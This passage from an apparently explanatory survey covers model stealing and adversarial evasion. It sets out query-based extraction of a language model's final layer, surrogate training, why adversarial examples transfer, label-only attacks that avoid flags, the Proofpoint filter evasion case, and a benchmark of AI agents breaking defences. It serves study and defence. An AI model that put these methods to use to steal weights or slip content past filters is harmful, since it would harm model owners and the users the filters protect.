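| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | Under 400 million | $8,000, estimated |

To protect OpenAI's weights, the researchers did not extract the last layer of the two GPT-3.5 models. At a hypothetical 100 queries a second, 20 million queries would take a little over two days and 400 million about 46 days, so the provider would have plenty of time to notice the larger extraction. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive, so these prices are historical.

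Stealing one layer does not give an attacker white-box access. To compute how the loss changes with the input, the attacker has to work backwards through W and then every layer inside g. The attack reveals almost nothing about g beyond the size of its output. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method further and no immediate practical use for the stolen layer.

Earlier methods can copy whole networks almost exactly by changing the input by tiny amounts and observing how the output responds, but they work only on small networks with a simple structure. A language model takes tokens as input, which an attacker cannot change by a tiny amount, and its components are too complicated for these methods. Modern networks are also orders of magnitude larger than any that researchers have copied this way, and commercial services round their outputs.

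*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that recover a model's architecture or weights by measuring a device's power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing. It distinguishes these attacks from ordinary copying because the attacker needs more than the ability to send queries.

### The cheaper imitation

Most research on model stealing tries to approximate a model's behaviour rather than recover its weights. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers that propose ways to do this, 47 of them for image classifiers. Their scale of query budgets for those attacks goes up to a million queries.

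Imitating a model can cost very little. In *Can't Steal?* (2022), a small imitation of an image encoder (a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use) cost $11.83 and took 0.62 hours on one processor, compared with $58.68 and 20 hours to train the original. At the paper's assumed prices, about $10 of the $11.83 went on some 10,000 queries and the rest on computing. *Can't Hide Behind the API* estimates that imitating a commercial embedding model costs under $300, including about $88 for OpenAI's answers or $68 for Cohere's. Cohere's model was easier to imitate than OpenAI's, probably because both it and the imitation started from BERT.

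How useful an imitation is for evasion depends on the sense in which it is similar to the target. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish three measures. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the imitation gets right. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. Transferability is the number of adversarial examples crafted on the imitation that also fool the target.

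High accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. If the target and its imitation each get 90 out of 100 images right but make mistakes on different images, they agree on only 80. An attacker cares most about inputs near the boundary between two answers, and a test on ordinary images may contain few of those. A company worried about a rival copying its product should therefore look at accuracy, and one worried about evasion should look at transferability. Many papers report only some of these measures, and Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared fairly.

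### From weights to a working attack

An attacker who has an exact copy of the weights still has to get the model running, obtain a useful gradient and write the code that searches for adversarial examples. This is routine for an undefended image classifier in a modern programming framework, but harder if the developer has added a defence or the code is old.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this labour AI agents could take over in *AutoAdvExBench*. They narrowed a list of published defences against adversarial examples to 211 papers with public code, but could reproduce only 46. The code for most of the others would not run after a few hours of work, often because it relied on outdated software. An attacker has to get a defence's code running before computing any gradients.

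The resulting test contains 51 real implementations and 24 simplified ones from a Google course on attacking defences. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within a fixed perturbation budget. It succeeds if the model's accuracy falls to less than half of its original value. The researchers had the agent work through four steps, and the best agent on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

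| Step | Real defences completed, out of 51 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on an image and get its outputs | 31 | Complicated custom code |
| Make the calculation differentiable, so that it has a gradient | 22 | Operations with no simple gradient |
| Take one step along the gradient | 13 | Gradients that exist but point nowhere useful |
| Take many steps | 11 | Misleading gradients that the agent failed to repair |

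Most failures happened before the attack itself began. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a programming framework, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

Each attempt was cheap, though, ranging from $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 for OpenAI's o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke only six to nine of the 51 real defences, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, but each success still cost only a few dollars. An attacker with many possible targets can therefore afford many failures, but one who needs to defeat a particular product cannot choose the easy cases.

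In March 2025 the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. By July, the conference version of the paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for a combination of agents. On the simplified defences, Opus 4 reached 79% and the combination 87%. Those models are more than a year old, so the scores probably understate what an attacker can automate now. In a related task, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods.

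The benchmark is an imperfect measure of the work an attacker must do. Carlini and colleagues warn that research code is often messier than commercial code but also much shorter. Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, and the agents might have seen those attacks in training, although giving them the attack paper did not help much. The agents also had the defence's source code, which an attacker who stole only the weights might not have.

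### The routes compared

The table leaves out the cost of delivering the finished input to the target. "Measured" means that researchers carried out the step and recorded the result, not that they observed criminals incurring that cost.

| Route | What the attacker gets | Cost and skill | Risk of being caught | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights, used unchanged | Exact weights | A download and ordinary programming | Very low | Estimate |
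| Published weights, fine-tuned by the company | A close relative; exact weights if only the last layer changed and the service returns raw scores | A download, plus about h queries to recover a changed last layer | Low | Estimate from the arithmetic |
| Unencrypted model in a phone app | Exact weights | Unpacking the app; possible for 41% of machine-learning apps in 2020 | Very low | Share measured; cost estimated |
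| Encrypted model in a phone app | Exact weights | Automated search of the phone's memory; worked for 43% or 66% of protected apps | Very low | Share measured; cost estimated |
| Model inside desktop software, as with Cylance | Knowledge of the model's weak points | Specialist work once, then pasting text | Low during analysis | Success rates measured; cost estimated |
| Accidental leak | Depends on the leak | Little money, but the attacker has to be lucky | Low to moderate | Estimate |
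| Deliberate theft from a leading developer | Exact weights | Attacker budgets from $1,000 to $1 billion | Moderate to high | RAND's definitions of attackers, not prices |
| Extraction through answers | One layer, up to an unknown mixing | $4 to $12 for small models; $2,000 to $8,000 for larger ones | Moderate, with millions of queries | Smaller sums measured; larger ones estimated |
| Imitation through answers | A surrogate, not the weights | $11.83 for a small image encoder; under $300 for a text embedding model | Low to moderate | Calculated from list prices |
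| Turning weights and code into an attack on a defended model | A working attack in up to 37% of cases by July 2025 | $0.51 to $3.74 per attempt in the March 2025 tests | Very low, since the work is offline | Success and price measured; risk estimated |

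## Why adversarial examples transfer between models

An attacker who uses a surrogate model instead of the target's weights will succeed if the change that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's loss enough. This depends largely on how closely the two models' gradients agree in direction, which researchers can measure. It is harder to explain why the gradients of separately trained models agree at all.

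### How much of the attack survives

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out the effect of a transferred attack for small changes. Write g_t for the gradient of the target's loss at the original input and g_s for the surrogate's. A small change δ raises the target's loss by about

δ · g_t,

which means multiplying each input's change by the matching entry of the gradient and adding up the results. Suppose the perturbation budget ε limits the length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). An attacker who has the weights points δ along g_t, and the loss rises by ε‖g_t‖. An attacker who has only the surrogate points δ along g_s, and the target's loss rises by

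ε‖g_t‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so it gives the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

As an invented example, suppose ε = 0.5, ‖g_t‖ = 4, and the target changes its answer once its loss has risen by 0.8. The white-box attack raises the loss by 2.0 and succeeds. With a cosine of 0.3, the transferred attack raises it by 0.6 and fails. For the transferred attack to succeed, the attacker has to increase ε to 0.8 / (4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.67, whereas the white-box attack needs only 0.2.

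A cosine of 0.3 may sound low, but a random change to a 784-pixel digit typically manages only about 0.04.

The calculation changes slightly if the budget limits how much any single input can change, as in the fast gradient sign method. The attack then gains on every input where the two gradients have the same sign and loses on the rest. If the signs agree on inputs that make up 65% of the target gradient's total size, the surviving share is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

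The same arithmetic explains why attackers often craft an example on several surrogates at once. As another illustration, suppose every model's gradient, including the target's, is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a part of length 2 that is peculiar to that model. If the peculiar parts are independent, they are nearly at right angles to one another and to the shared part. Each gradient then has length √(1 + 4) = √5, and the cosine between any two is 1/(√5 × √5) = 0.20. Averaging the gradients of n surrogates leaves the shared part alone and shrinks the peculiar part to 2/√n, so

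cos θ = 1 / (√5 × √(1 + 4/n)).

| Surrogates averaged | Cosine with the target's gradient | Budget needed in the example above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The cosine never exceeds 0.45 because part of the target is unique to it, and adding more surrogates cannot recover that part. Real surrogates often share a design or training data, and so have some of the same quirks, which means that averaging them helps less than it does in the table.

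Demontis and colleagues tested how the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients affects transfer, using images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker sent no queries. When a surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the target's, the transferred attack came closer to matching the white-box attack. The formula is only approximate for deep networks, and a real attacker cannot compute the cosine without the target's gradient.

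A transfer rate averaged over many inputs is also a poor guide to any single input. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which Katzir and Elovici found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example would transfer to an unseen model. This matters most to attackers who have much to lose from a failed attempt.

### Why the gradients agree

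Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Many networks use components such as the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. According to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Goodfellow and colleagues held that adversarial examples fill continuous regions along the direction of the gradient's signs. Models trained for the same task learn similar functions, so a step in that direction should harm many of them. In a purely linear model, the gradient is always a multiple of the weights, so two linear models with similar weights have well-aligned gradients for every input.

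*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) took this idea to an extreme with an attack that uses no surrogate model. The attack shifted images of handwritten 3s and 7s a fixed distance in the direction from the average image of their own digit towards the average image of the other. People could still read the digits, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model and from 99.3% to 43% for a simple, fully connected neural network. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, fell only from 99.9% to 76%. An attacker with only sample data can evidently cause many errors on an easy task, but fewer in a model that is further from linear.

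The explanation also fits photographs less well. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) says Goodfellow and colleagues thought that adversarial changes line up with a model's weights. It cites a later study showing that they do not for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the cause lies in the data. They define a feature as any number f(x) that one can compute from the input, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if, on average over the data,

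y · f(x) > 0,

so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst change within the budget to every input. A feature that meets the first condition and fails the second is predictive but fragile. A faint texture that is common in photographs of cats might be one, if a slight change could erase it. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any predictive feature, fragile or not. Two models trained on similar data will probably pick up many of the same fragile features, and a change that reverses one of these will mislead both models.

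To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on photographs with the wrong labels. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph they picked a new class, made a small adversarial change that led an ordinary network to choose that class, and changed the label to match. A person would still see a dog, for example, but the label might now be "cat". They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They did the same with a simplified version of ImageNet:

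| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. When the new classes were random, the visible content of a photograph had almost no connection with its label, so the networks must have learned mainly from the adversarial changes. The last row shows more clearly that these changes contained real information about the new class. If every dog has the label "cat", a network that relies on what people see will learn to get dogs wrong, yet the networks still got 43.7% of the test photographs right.

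To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on the mislabelled images and measured how often examples crafted on the original network fooled ordinary networks of each design. The designs that learned most from the mislabelled images were also the easiest to fool. Five designs are a small sample, but we would expect this result if transfer depends on shared fragile features.

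The theory does not cover every adversarial example. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not transfer, and a network trained on them learned little of use. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, confirmed both results on CIFAR-10. Their networks reached 62.0% and 33.4% accuracy when trained on ordinary adversarial examples with the wrong labels. They then crafted examples that fooled one network but not a group of similar networks. Training on these gave 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of one set of weights, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs.

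How common these bugs are depends on the perturbation budget. Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and checked how much each successful example changed the average output of four others, which had the same design but different random starting weights. They compared this shift with the usual difference in output between photographs of the two classes:

| Budget, as a share of the brightness range | Examples that moved the other networks by less than a tenth of the usual difference |
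|---|---|
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

This helps to explain why Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that the smallest changes often failed to transfer, while larger ones transferred much more often. Their test made transfer easy, though, because all five networks had the same design and training data. Bugs might remain common at higher budgets if the surrogate and target differed more.

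Adversarial examples may not transfer between models trained on similar data if the models use that data differently. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of two inputs. Both were trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that their values had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two values now distinguished the digits, but only the quadratic model could use it. Both models were still easy to fool, the quadratic one by reversing the sign of the central pixels, but neither model's adversarial examples fooled the other. The data was artificial, and the researchers left open whether any real dataset has this property.

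### How much room the attacker has

A transferred attack can succeed without pointing in the best direction. In the invented example above, the target changed its answer once its loss had risen by 0.8, and the largest possible rise was 2.0, so any direction whose cosine with the best direction is at least 0.4 would work. Tramèr and colleagues proved that if the required cosine is c, at most 1/c² mutually perpendicular directions can meet it. For c = 0.4, that allows six directions. Doubling the budget halves c to 0.2 and allows 25, provided the model has at least that many inputs. With more directions available, two models are more likely to share some.

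They searched for such directions in two fully connected digit classifiers, allowing changes of length 5. On average they found 44 directions that fooled the surrogate, about 25 of which also fooled the target. Random combinations of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions. About 15 fooled the surrogate and only two transferred, although random combinations still fooled the target 63% of the time. The allowed change was large, since a change of length 5 spread evenly over 784 pixels moves each by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

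Photographs also seem to have many adversarial directions. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports more than 50 for 30% of the images tested on Inception v3, an image classifier, but this count for one model does not show how many of the directions another model would share. *PubDef* (2023) examined 264 adversarial examples for each of three CIFAR-10 photographs, crafted on various public models. It found some evidence that the examples lay in a few shared directions, but only for those crafted on models hardened by adversarial training.

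Transfer depends on how far an input is moved as well as in which direction. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far they had to move an image of a digit before each model changed its classification. In the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 from it. An attacker who goes slightly further than necessary to fool the surrogate will therefore usually fool the target too. Examples from a method that sought smaller changes and stopped close to the surrogate's boundary transferred only 17% of the time, compared with 95% for examples made with a single full-length gradient step.

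When the target had undergone adversarial training, the gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63. The attack was still well within budget, since 1.64 + 0.63 is less than half of the 5 allowed. Later experiments with photographs are more encouraging for defenders. *RobustBlack* (2024) cites research in which examples crafted on ordinary networks did not transfer to adversarially trained ones. Measurements by Crawford and colleagues suggest why. Using gradients from a group of similar networks, they needed an average change of about 3/255 to shift the features used by an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 13/255 for a hardened one. A typical budget of 8/255 covers the first change but not the second.

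### Which surrogates transfer best

Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models generally make better surrogates. They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each type of model, mostly by changing how strongly the training penalised large weights. Attacks crafted on the simpler versions transferred better on average, and they did almost as well when the surrogate had only a fifth of the training data.

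They attribute this to the shape of the loss. A complex model's loss has many small peaks that depend on the exact data it learned from. An attacker climbing the gradient can get stuck on one of these, and the target may not have a peak in the same place. A simpler model has a smoother loss, which leads the attacker towards regions where other models also make mistakes, though these examples need larger changes. According to Demontis and colleagues, a smoother surrogate can lead to better attacks than the target's own gradient. This may also explain an odd result from Goodfellow and colleagues, in which a hardened network was slightly more vulnerable to examples from another network than to those crafted with its own gradient.

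Simple surrogates even worked against random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient to follow. One tree distinguished 8s from 9s partly by checking whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, and the tree gave the wrong answer. Random forests were much harder to fool in a second experiment, on Android malware, where the attacker could add at most 30 features to an app, such as permissions or web addresses. Changing so few features was unlikely to affect every tree.

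Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, compare crafting an adversarial example to training a model. The surrogate corresponds to the training data and the target to the test data, so an example can overfit the surrogate just as a model can overfit its training data. To avoid this, they look for changes that keep the surrogate's loss high throughout the surrounding region. They report better transfer than six earlier methods on ImageNet-style photographs. The theory is less settled, and *RobustBlack* notes conflicting results on whether flatter regions help.

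Adversarial training also produces good surrogates, according to *Defense That Attacks* (2025). The study estimated which parts of an image mattered most to each model, and found that hardened models relied more on meaningful parts of the object, while ordinary ones often relied on small patches that other designs ignored. This seems to conflict with Ilyas and colleagues' theory that fragile features carry the attack, but both may hold if an attacker has to alter sturdier features to fool a hardened surrogate and ordinary models use those features too. If so, a company that publishes a hardened model may be giving attackers a better surrogate for attacking other companies' models.

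Ordinary surrogates can still work well when they are closely related to the target. *Defense That Attacks* gives the example of smaller and larger versions of the same design, such as EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7.

### When transfer should fail

If shared features cause transfer, it should weaken when the surrogate and target learn from different data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) tested this on 60 detectors of fake or manipulated faces, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (ordinary photographs or face recognition) and five sets of training images. The study compared pairs of detectors that shared one of these characteristics with pairs that did not, holding the others constant. The attacker tried to make fake faces pass as real, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using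 either AutoAttack, a standard bundle of methods, or CW-EOT, which looks for changes that still work after small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise.

| What the surrogate and target shared | Added success, AutoAttack (percentage points) | Added success, CW-EOT (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
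| Broad type of design only | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Shared data mattered a great deal under CW-EOT, as Ilyas and colleagues' theory would suggest, but much less under AutoAttack, so the best surrogate depends on the attack. Pretraining helped under both, which is a concern for companies that adapt published models. Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients, so they could not check whether better alignment was the reason. They also trained each detector only once, so they cannot tell how much of the variation came from chance in training.

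A model's owner could choose which surrogates to test against by how similar they are to the model. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, suggest comparing networks' internal responses to the same inputs, then attacking with both similar and dissimilar surrogates. They based this on earlier work linking such similarity to attack success, but did not test their procedure.

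Preprocessing can also make an attack fail. Suppose the target halves an image's resolution by averaging neighbouring pixels. If the attacker brightens one pixel by 0.1 and darkens the neighbour it is averaged with by the same amount, the average doesn't change, whereas brightening both by 0.1 raises the average by 0.1. The resizing step is effectively part of the target, so it changes the target's gradient with respect to the original image, and this affects the cosine between that gradient and the surrogate's. An attacker who knows about the step can add it to the surrogate.

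Crawford and colleagues' experiments suggest that preprocessing would mainly stop adversarial examples that were unlikely to transfer anyway. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples still produced the attacker's chosen class 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the examples designed not to transfer were classified correctly again. But the attacked network had been trained with the same kinds of alteration, and preprocessing that was new to the surrogate could weaken the attack more.

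Demontis and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows which inputs the target uses. For images, these are the pixels, but two malware detectors may measure entirely different properties of the same file. Tramèr and colleagues make a similar point with two hypothetical models that each use a separate half of the inputs. An attack designed for one model would leave the other's inputs unchanged.

Targeted attacks should transfer less often than untargeted ones. With ten classes, an untargeted attack can aim for the closest of the nine wrong classes, while a targeted attack must make its chosen class score higher than all nine others. If transfer came only from close boundaries, an example could easily cross into one wrong class on the surrogate and another on the target. Shared features make targeted transfer more likely. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, new networks learned to recognise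 a class from changes designed to imitate it, so different models must respond to those changes in much the same way. With a large enough perturbation budget, the same wrong answer should therefore transfer. Tramèr and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, and their count of 25 shared directions does not show how many would lead to a class of the attacker's choice.

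## How attacks are made without the weights

A query attack exposes the attacker more than a transfer attack does, because the target's owner receives every failed attempt, while work on a surrogate model happens offline. The attacks that take the least effort often combine the two methods.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Sometimes the attacker can download a model for the same task or train one on public data. If not, the target itself can label the training data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to do this with nothing but the label that the target gives each input:

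1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a network design that suits the task.
3. Send the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate on the labelled inputs.
5. Make an altered copy of each input, add the copies to the set, and return to step 3.

The altered copy is

x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y),

where F_y is the surrogate's score for the label y that the target gave to x, and λ is a small step (0.1 in the experiments). The copies therefore explore directions in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, where it most needs correcting. When the researchers queried the target with random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the real inputs.

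They tested the method on MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on digits they uploaded but did not reveal its design. They drew 100 digits on a laptop's trackpad and doubled the set six times to get 6,400 images for training a surrogate. The surrogate recognised only 67% of ordinary test digits, but this was evidently good enough for evasion, since the service misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples crafted on the surrogate, at a budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. When the surrogate started from 150 standard test images instead, the service misclassified 84.24%.

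Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, repeated the attack on digit classifiers that they had trained through Amazon's and Google's services. They used two kinds of surrogate, a deep network and logistic regression (a linear model). To save queries, they doubled the surrogate's initial training set of 100 images only three times, then added 400 new images in each of three further rounds, for a total of 100 × 2³ + 400 × 3 = 2,000 images. The table gives the share of altered digits that each service misclassified.

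| Queries | Amazon, deep surrogate | Amazon, linear surrogate | Google, deep surrogate | Google, linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with the saving | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The services already misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits, so the attack caused slightly fewer of the errors than these rates suggest. The targets were also easy. According to Amazon's documentation, its service used logistic regression, which has little resistance to adversarial examples, and handwritten digits are among the simplest images to imitate. Three years later, Suya, Chi and colleagues wrote in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) that surrogates trained through queries had had limited success against complex targets.

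An attacker can use a surrogate to defeat defences that merely hide the gradient. Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation, a training method that flattens a model's gradient near its training data. It stopped a single-step attack that used the model's own weights, but not the same attack crafted on a surrogate, whose gradient was still useful. Adversarial training worked better if the perturbations used in training were large enough. A digit classifier trained this way with a perturbation budget of 0.3 misclassified 1.31% of the transferred examples at that budget, compared with 38.54% for one trained at 0.15.

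### The Proofpoint email filter

In 2019 two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, used a surrogate against Proofpoint's commercial email filter. The filter wrote scores from its machine-learning model into the headers of the emails it processed. Pearce and Landers collected these scores, trained a copy of the model on them, and used the copy to find which text got good or bad scores. According to the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, emails written with this knowledge got better scores from the real filter.

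This was a good-word attack with much of the guesswork removed. A spammer normally learns only whether a message arrived, but a numerical score also shows whether each change helped. The case shows that a working product can leak what an attacker needs to train a surrogate, although the public vulnerability record, CVE-2019-20634, gives no success rate for getting spam delivered. A vendor would lose little by removing the scores from emails that outsiders can read.

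### Making an example transfer

Researchers have developed several families of methods to stop an adversarial example from overfitting its surrogate, each aimed at a different kind of detail.

Momentum deals with small bumps in the surrogate's loss. An ordinary multi-step attack follows the gradient at its current position, so a bump can send it the wrong way. With momentum, the attack keeps a running total g of the gradients so far:

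g_new = μ · g_old + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁
x_new = x_old + α · sign(g_new)

Here μ sets how much of the old total to keep, and α is the step size. Dividing by ‖∇ₓJ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, stops any one step from dominating the total. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradient for one pixel is +0.3, −0.2, +0.3 and −0.2 over four steps. The ordinary attack would alternately brighten and darken the pixel. The attack with momentum follows the sign of the running total, which is +0.3, +0.1, +0.4 and +0.2, so it brightens the pixel at every step.

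Random input transformations reduce an attack's dependence on the exact layout of the pixels. Before computing each gradient, the attacker slightly resizes the image and pads its edges at random, so that only changes that work in many positions remain. Related methods described by Zhang and colleagues average the gradient over darker copies of the image, or mix in a little of an image from another class. Another blurs the gradient, which has roughly the same effect as averaging over many shifted copies but takes much less computing. Attackers can combine these methods with momentum. The extra computing happens on their own machines and adds no queries.

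Attackers can depend less on any single surrogate by using an ensemble. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu and colleagues (2016) crafted examples to fool a weighted average of several networks' predictions. Averaging favours the part of the gradient that the models share. The benefit is clearest for targeted attacks, which rarely transfer from a single model. In Suya and colleagues' tests on ImageNet photographs, examples made with the best single surrogate caused the target to predict the chosen wrong class in 0.2% of cases. With an ensemble, the rate was higher but still only 3.4%.

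A surrogate's final layers may also combine features in a way specific to that model. Feature-level losses therefore measure the attack's effect in a hidden layer instead of at the output. If h(x) is the list of activations in that layer, the attacker might choose the change δ that maximises ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖, or one that suppresses the features most important for recognising the object. This should transfer well if the target relies on similar features, even if it combines them differently.

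Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, took a more drastic approach to overfitting, using an attack with too few parameters to capture much detail of the surrogate. They compute the change to an image by sliding a filter, a 3-by-3 grid of weights, across it, as edge-detection software does. The attacker tunes these nine numbers on a surrogate and can then apply them to any image without computing another gradient. The filters transferred well between networks, with success rates of 30% to 80% according to the abstract. However, the paper's limit on image quality allows a typical change of up to a tenth of the brightness range, about three times a budget of 8/255.

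### Searching with queries

If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient by experiment. Raising one input value slightly, lowering it by the same amount and comparing the two scores gives the slope for that value:

slope ≈ [f(x + βe) − f(x − βe)] / 2β,

where f is now the score of interest, e picks out the single value to change and β is the size of the nudge. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a complete estimate takes 301,056 queries, and the attack needs a new one after every step. Suya and colleagues report that an early attack of this type, ZOO, needed more than two million queries per ImageNet photograph on average. Later methods nudge all the values at once in a random direction, which can reduce the cost of a rough estimate to two queries.

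Other score-based attacks do not use the gradient. Square Attack changes randomly placed squares in the image by the full perturbation budget and keeps each change that makes the target less confident in the right answer. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) tested it with 500 queries per photograph and pixel changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the usual 8/255. It fooled ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on 98% of 100 photographs, but ViT-B, a vision transformer, on only 26%. Even with such large changes, whether a few hundred queries are enough can depend on the target.

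Attackers who don't mind visible marks can search a smaller set of possible changes. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) draws thin coloured bars over about 2% of the picture, then tries moving or replacing them and keeps the changes that improve the score. With a limit of 10,000 queries, this fooled ResNet-50 on 98.4% of 500 photographs, using 796 queries on average. When the attack had to produce a chosen wrong class, the success rate fell to 43.0% and the average rose to 7,544 queries, counting each failure as 10,000.

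Many services return only a label, or only accept or block the input. HopSkipJump, a widely used label-only attack, starts with an image that the target puts in a different class from the original. It searches between the two images until it finds the boundary where the label changes. It then sends many slightly altered copies of the boundary image and records which side of the boundary each one falls on. Averaging the results gives an estimate of the gradient. The attack takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original, and repeats.

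The first attack to search along the boundary needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023). In that paper's tests on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump took 3,591 queries to bring the median change down to 8/255. Stopping early leaves a much larger change. In Chistyakova and Pautov's tests on the same type of network, the largest pixel change still averaged 0.36 after about 500 queries. About a quarter of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues allowed outsiders at least 1,000 queries, so such a search would be possible on some systems but not on many others.

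### The cost of getting flagged

Counting queries treats them all as equally expensive, but a security filter responds differently to different inputs. Someone who uploads a thousand holiday photographs to a social network may attract no attention. Someone who uploads a thousand forbidden images will probably lose the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore calculate the attacker's cost as

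cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter classifies as bad, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

They compared HopSkipJump with RayS, another label-only attack. RayS moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, then reverses the direction for blocks of pixels to see whether the boundary gets closer. The query counts below are the medians they measured for a change of 8/255. The prices and the limit on accounts are invented.

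| | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 3,591 | 328 |
| Flagged queries | 1,789 | 244 |
| Cost at $0.001 per query, with no extra cost for a flag | $3.59 | $0.33 |
| Cost if each flag adds $1 | $1,792.59 | $244.33 |
| Accounts needed if the platform closes each one after 10 flags | 179 | 25 |

RayS is the better attack on either measure, but when flagged queries are counted, an attack that seemed almost free requires hundreds of dollars or dozens of accounts. RayS's advantage also shrinks from about eleven-fold to about seven-fold, because the filter flags three-quarters of its queries and only half of HopSkipJump's. The experiment used an ordinary photograph classifier and treated the original class as forbidden content, so the proportions could differ for a real filter.

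An attacker can reduce the number of flags by searching for the boundary more cautiously. If 1,000 small steps separate an image that the filter accepts from one that it blocks, the usual method, a binary search, halves the remaining range with each query and finds the boundary in about 10 queries, roughly half of them flagged. Starting at the accepted end and moving one step at a time takes up to 1,000 queries but causes only one flag. An attacker who can tolerate two flags needs at most 45 queries. The attacker jumps forward 45 steps, then 44, then 43 and so on until the filter blocks an image, then returns to the last accepted position and moves forward one step at a time. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle with the same solution, which is to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when one has only a few eggs to break.

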